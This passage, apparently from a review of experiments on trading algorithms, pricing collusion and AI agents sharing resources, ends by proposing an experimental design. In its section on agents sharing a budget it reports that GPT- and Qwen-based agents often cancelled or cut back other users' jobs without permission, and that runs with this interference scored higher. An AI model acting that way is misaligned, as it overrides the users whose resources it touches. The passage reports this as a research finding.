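Most subjects in these experiments were students who traded for an hour or two against programs with a few fixed rules. Asparouhova and colleagues argue that professionals would be at least as eager to use algorithms as their student subjects, who used them heavily despite having little training. But professionals may also know more about what can go wrong, so they might use algorithms either more or less than the students did. Bao and colleagues note that most results on earnings come from markets with induced values, where prices tend to settle near equilibrium. It is an open question how the same algorithms would perform among people in a market that produces bubbles.

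Everything a subject wants in these markets can also be measured in money, which makes efficiency easy to calculate. There is no such common unit for comparing the requests of two patients at a clinic when one needs an appointment before Friday and the other would rather not move theirs. A researcher studying such a setting has to decide how much weight to give each request, and the results depend on that decision.

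The number of independent markets is another limit, because people who react to the same prices don't provide independent evidence. If *N* people trade in markets of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between the results of people in the same market, then

effective number of observations = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

With 64 people in eight markets, the effective number of independent observations is 64 if ρ, the correlation between people in the same market, is zero, about 14 if it is 0.5, and 8 if it is 1. All the traders in a market share the same price or bubble, so for those outcomes the sample size is the number of markets.

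The way people are matched can further reduce the number of independent observations. In one condition of the economist Tobias Werner's pricing experiment, *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), each market had three people, and Werner reshuffled them within groups of nine between games. Anyone in a group could influence the others indirectly, so 63 people gave only 7 independent observations. In another condition, each player faced a single algorithm that had stopped learning and so couldn't carry anything over from one player to the next. Of the 64 people in this condition, half only collected the algorithm's earnings, and the other 32 each gave an independent observation.

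Giving each person a separate market is an efficient way to get more evidence, but it can't show how people influence each other, for example by undercutting or following a trend. It also doesn't add evidence about other algorithms. If one language model trades in all 32 markets, the researcher learns about 32 people but only one model.

### Firms that leave their prices to an algorithm

Pricing experiments are the most similar to the trading experiments. *Human-Algorithm Interaction* (Normann and Sternberg, 2021) studies markets in which three firms sell the same product and customers buy from the cheapest. In each round, each firm chooses a high or a low price and earns the profit shown in the table.

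| Rivals' prices | Own price high | Own price low |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | 800 | 1,440 |
| One high, one low | 0 | 720 |
| Both low | 0 | 480 |

A firm earns more in any single round by setting a low price, whatever its rivals do. But if all three firms keep their prices high, each earns 800 instead of 480, at the customers' expense. When firms do this without an agreement, economists call it tacit collusion.

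The experiment had 309 participants, who played three games of 20 to 24 rounds, with a new random grouping for each game. In half of the sessions, an algorithm made one firm's decisions. It started with the high price. After that, its chance of choosing the high price equaled the share of its two rivals that had done so in the previous round (100, 50 or 0 percent). A participant who made no decisions received that firm's profit.

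Normann and Sternberg also varied what people knew. Some knew whether an algorithm was present. The others knew only that there was a 50 percent chance, which was true because half of these sessions had one. The next table shows how often firms chose the high price in rounds 6 to 19.

| What people knew | No algorithm, first → third game | One algorithm, first → third game |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent chance of an algorithm | 12% → 22% | 11% → 51% |
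| Whether there was one | 23% → 28% | 16% → 38% |

With both kinds of information combined, the algorithm significantly raised prices in the second and third games. The percentages include the algorithm's choices, but the four conditions rank in the same order when only people's choices are counted. People were less likely than the algorithm to choose the high price after a round in which one rival had chosen it and the other had chosen the low price. They did so 26 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the algorithm.

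When people knew for certain whether they faced an algorithm, its effect was smaller and not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that disclosure protects customers, because each condition had just four sessions and the difference between the effects with and without that knowledge could easily be due to chance.

The firm with the algorithm earned less than its rivals because it sometimes kept its price high while a rival undercut it. Fast ZIP traders similarly lost money to people by conceding too readily. Normann and Sternberg conclude that each firm would like its rivals to adopt the algorithm first.

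People were also bad at recognising the algorithm. At the end, those who had been unsure whether an algorithm was present put the chance at 58 percent on average when there had been none and 46 percent when there had been one. They seem to have blamed failed cooperation on a program. The exact percentages are unreliable, though, because the payment rule for these guesses rewarded exaggeration. A guess of *x* percent earned 2*x*/100 euros if an algorithm was present and 2 − 2*x*/100 if not. Someone who believed the chance was 60 percent could therefore expect €1.04 from answering 60 but €1.20 from answering 100.

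### Does the result hold for other algorithms and other markets?

The effect on prices depends on the number of firms and on the algorithm. *Hybrid collusion*, an earlier version of the paper, also covered markets with four firms, where adding an algorithm made no significant difference. Werner used an algorithm that had learned its strategy by trial and error in simulations against copies of itself. Markets where one of three firms used it were more competitive than markets of three people, the opposite of what Normann and Sternberg found. His experiment also allowed six prices instead of two, which may also have contributed to the difference.

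In both experiments, the researchers decided which firms used an algorithm. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Hans-Theo Normann, Tobias Werner and two colleagues let the participants decide. Three hundred people played five games in markets with two firms, where customers would pay at most 4. One group always set its own prices. People in a second group could let Werner's algorithm make all their decisions for a game, and did so 53 percent of the time. A third group could ask the algorithm for advice and override it, and 82 percent did.

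When both firms handed their decisions to the algorithm, the price was always 4, the highest that customers would pay. In the first game, the option of full delegation led to higher prices than in the group without an algorithm. By the last game, the order had reversed, and the average price was 3.1 without an algorithm, 2.7 with the option of full delegation and 2.2 with advice. After the first game, both firms delegated in only about a quarter of the markets that allowed full delegation. In the rest, at least one person was free to undercut. People who received advice often overrode it, while people without an algorithm gradually learned to keep prices high.

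A researcher who had tested only two copies of this algorithm would have predicted the highest possible prices. This is a good reason to be cautious about the simulations in which reinforcement-learning traders collude, because those simulations leave out how people decide whether to use such a program and when to overrule it.

### Agents that share a budget or a calendar

AI agents that work for different people often have to share something that has no price. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested language models in four such settings:

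- Researchers' agents run jobs on a shared overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that a language model processes.
- Programmers' agents share the machines that test code changes before a release.
- Patients' agents look for urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic.
- Personal assistants put together a group's food order or travel booking.

In each setting, the researchers compared a team of agents, one for each user, with a single coordinator agent that served everyone. The table shows Claude Opus 5's results as a percentage of the best possible outcome. For the clinic, this is the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time while the patient they displaced got a new one.

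| Setting | Coordinator | Team that can exchange messages |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% |
| Code changes | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. Across the models tested, the coordinator fulfilled it about twice as often as the team.

No people took part in the study. Scripts or language models produced the users' messages. The study therefore provides evidence about agents that represent people, but not about how people would react to those agents. A real user might notice that a job had stalled and step in, or give the agent worse instructions than the script did.

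The teams failed for different reasons. When larger groups shared the token budget, many agents did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. In the group orders, the special request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but often after that agent had started its final turn. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, Opus 5 fulfilled 73 percent of the requests, compared with 46 percent in reruns without it.

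Separate agents don't have to do worse than a coordinator. In the clinic, three extra instructions, such as never sending an urgent patient away with an alternative to a same-day visit, raised the Opus 5 team's success rate to 95 percent. That is higher than the coordinator's rate, but the comparison favours the team because the coordinator didn't have these instructions.

Like allocative efficiency, a group's total score may not reflect things its members would object to. The agents built on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without permission, around four to seven times per run on the token budget. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same task without it. Another language model judged whether the owners had agreed, and nobody checked its judgments against a person's.

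### What these settings have in common with a trading market

| | Trading experiments | Pricing experiments | Agents sharing a resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices decide who gets what | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anonymity | Yes | Partly, since the same rivals return each round | No |
| Rivalry | Yes | Yes | Partly, since compromises help the group |
| Language | Rarely | No | Yes |
| Delegation by users | In a few | Yes | Yes |
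| Lasting relationships | Rarely | For one game | For one task |
| Human participants | Yes | Yes | No |

Findings about who exploits whom may well carry over between trading markets and pricing markets, since both involve prices and rivalry. The main difference is that a firm in a pricing market sees what each rival did and meets the same rivals again, so it can reward or punish them. In an anonymous double auction, a trader can't tell which seller undercut the others. We therefore can't infer much about a stock exchange from results on collusion between three known firms, or about repeated pricing from how quickly a ZIP trader concedes.

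The shared-resource tasks differ more from the laboratory markets. In an auction, a bid shows something about how much a unit is worth to the bidder, and higher bids take priority. Agents sharing the token budget knew only what their own user told them about deadlines and consequences, and what the other agents chose to tell them. Missing information about priorities seems to explain much of the loss in the code-change setting. When every agent knew the release manager's order of priority and a lead agent dropped the least important change, teams reached 97 percent of the best outcome. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without a lead.

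A price might supply the same information. Each user could receive an equal number of credits, which the agents could use to bid for tokens. Gode and Sunder's random traders suggest that simple auction rules can produce most of the available surplus even without skilled traders. But traders built on GPT-5.4 missed much of the surplus in Smith's auction, so language models might waste a shared budget even with a price. Paliskara and colleagues tested leads, instructions and platform rules, and an auction for tokens would be a natural addition.

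None of these experiments covers relationships that last for weeks, in which people learn what a particular agent is like and decide whether to trust it. Most trading experiments can't test this because they deliberately prevent traders from recognising each other.

### A design for comparing simple rules with language models

The most direct way to extend the trading experiments would be to have people trade with a simple rule in some markets and with a language model in others. A full design varies whether an algorithm trades, whether people are told about it, and which type of algorithm it is. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells. With eight markets per cell and four people per market, the experiment needs 8 × 8 × 4 = 256 people.

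However, in a market where no algorithm trades, only the type of algorithm that people hear about can vary. If they hear about none, the "simple rule" and "language model" cells are the same ordinary human market, so there are seven distinct conditions.

| What trades besides people | What people hear | Markets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 16 |
| Simple rule | Nothing | 8 |
| Language model | Nothing | 8 |
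| Nothing | A simple rule may be trading | 8 |
| Simple rule | A simple rule may be trading | 8 |
| Nothing | A language model may be trading | 8 |
| Language model | A language model may be trading | 8 |

Merging the two identical cells keeps the total at 64 markets and makes the baseline, the ordinary human market, more reliable. A researcher with less money could run only eight baseline markets and recruit 224 people.

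Normann and Sternberg's "50 percent chance" wording would keep the announcements true, since half of the markets with each announcement have an algorithm. Traders who hear the same announcement then have the same information, so any difference between their markets with and without an algorithm must come from the algorithm's trading. To measure the effect of the announcement itself, the researcher compares markets that have different announcements but no algorithm, as Farjam and Kirchkamp did in their bubble experiment.

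Adding an algorithm to four people would also make the market larger. To avoid this, one of the four recruits can give up their place to the algorithm and receive its earnings. Every market then has four traders, and the researcher can compare the algorithm's earnings with those of people who started with the same cash and shares in the human-only markets. In the unannounced conditions, the researcher has to tell the recruit who sits out in private, or the others will guess that an algorithm has taken that person's place.

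The share with a constant value of 14 that Henning and colleagues used would suit this experiment, because people and language models have already traded it separately. In a call market like theirs, taking several seconds to answer doesn't put a model at a disadvantage. Both algorithms should have the same information. If the simple rule is given the value of 14 and the language model has to work it out, a difference in results could come from the information rather than the type of algorithm. The researcher should also use one fixed version of the model, since updates can change how it trades, and save its instructions and every reply.

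Experimenters should ask participants before trading starts what they expect a program to do. The answers would show whether the two announcements create different expectations. If participants also guess whether an algorithm is present, the payment rule should reward honest answers. The experiment on delegated pricing used such a rule.

The last table shows how large an effect on mispricing must be for a standard test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. It gives each effect as a multiple of the typical variation between markets.

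| Question | Markets compared | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Does an algorithm's trading matter? | 32 with 32 | 0.7 |
| Does an announcement matter? | 32 with 32 | 0.7 |
| Do the two types trade differently? | 16 with 16 | 1.0 |
| Does the announced type matter when no algorithm trades? | 8 with 8 | 1.5 |
| Does an announcement change the effect of an algorithm's trading? | Four groups of 16 | 1.4 |

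With this design, the researcher could answer the first two questions fairly well. The last question matters most for disclosure rules, but 256 people are too few to answer it unless the effect is very large. To detect a difference of 0.7 for that question too, the researcher would need four times as many markets, or 1,024 people.
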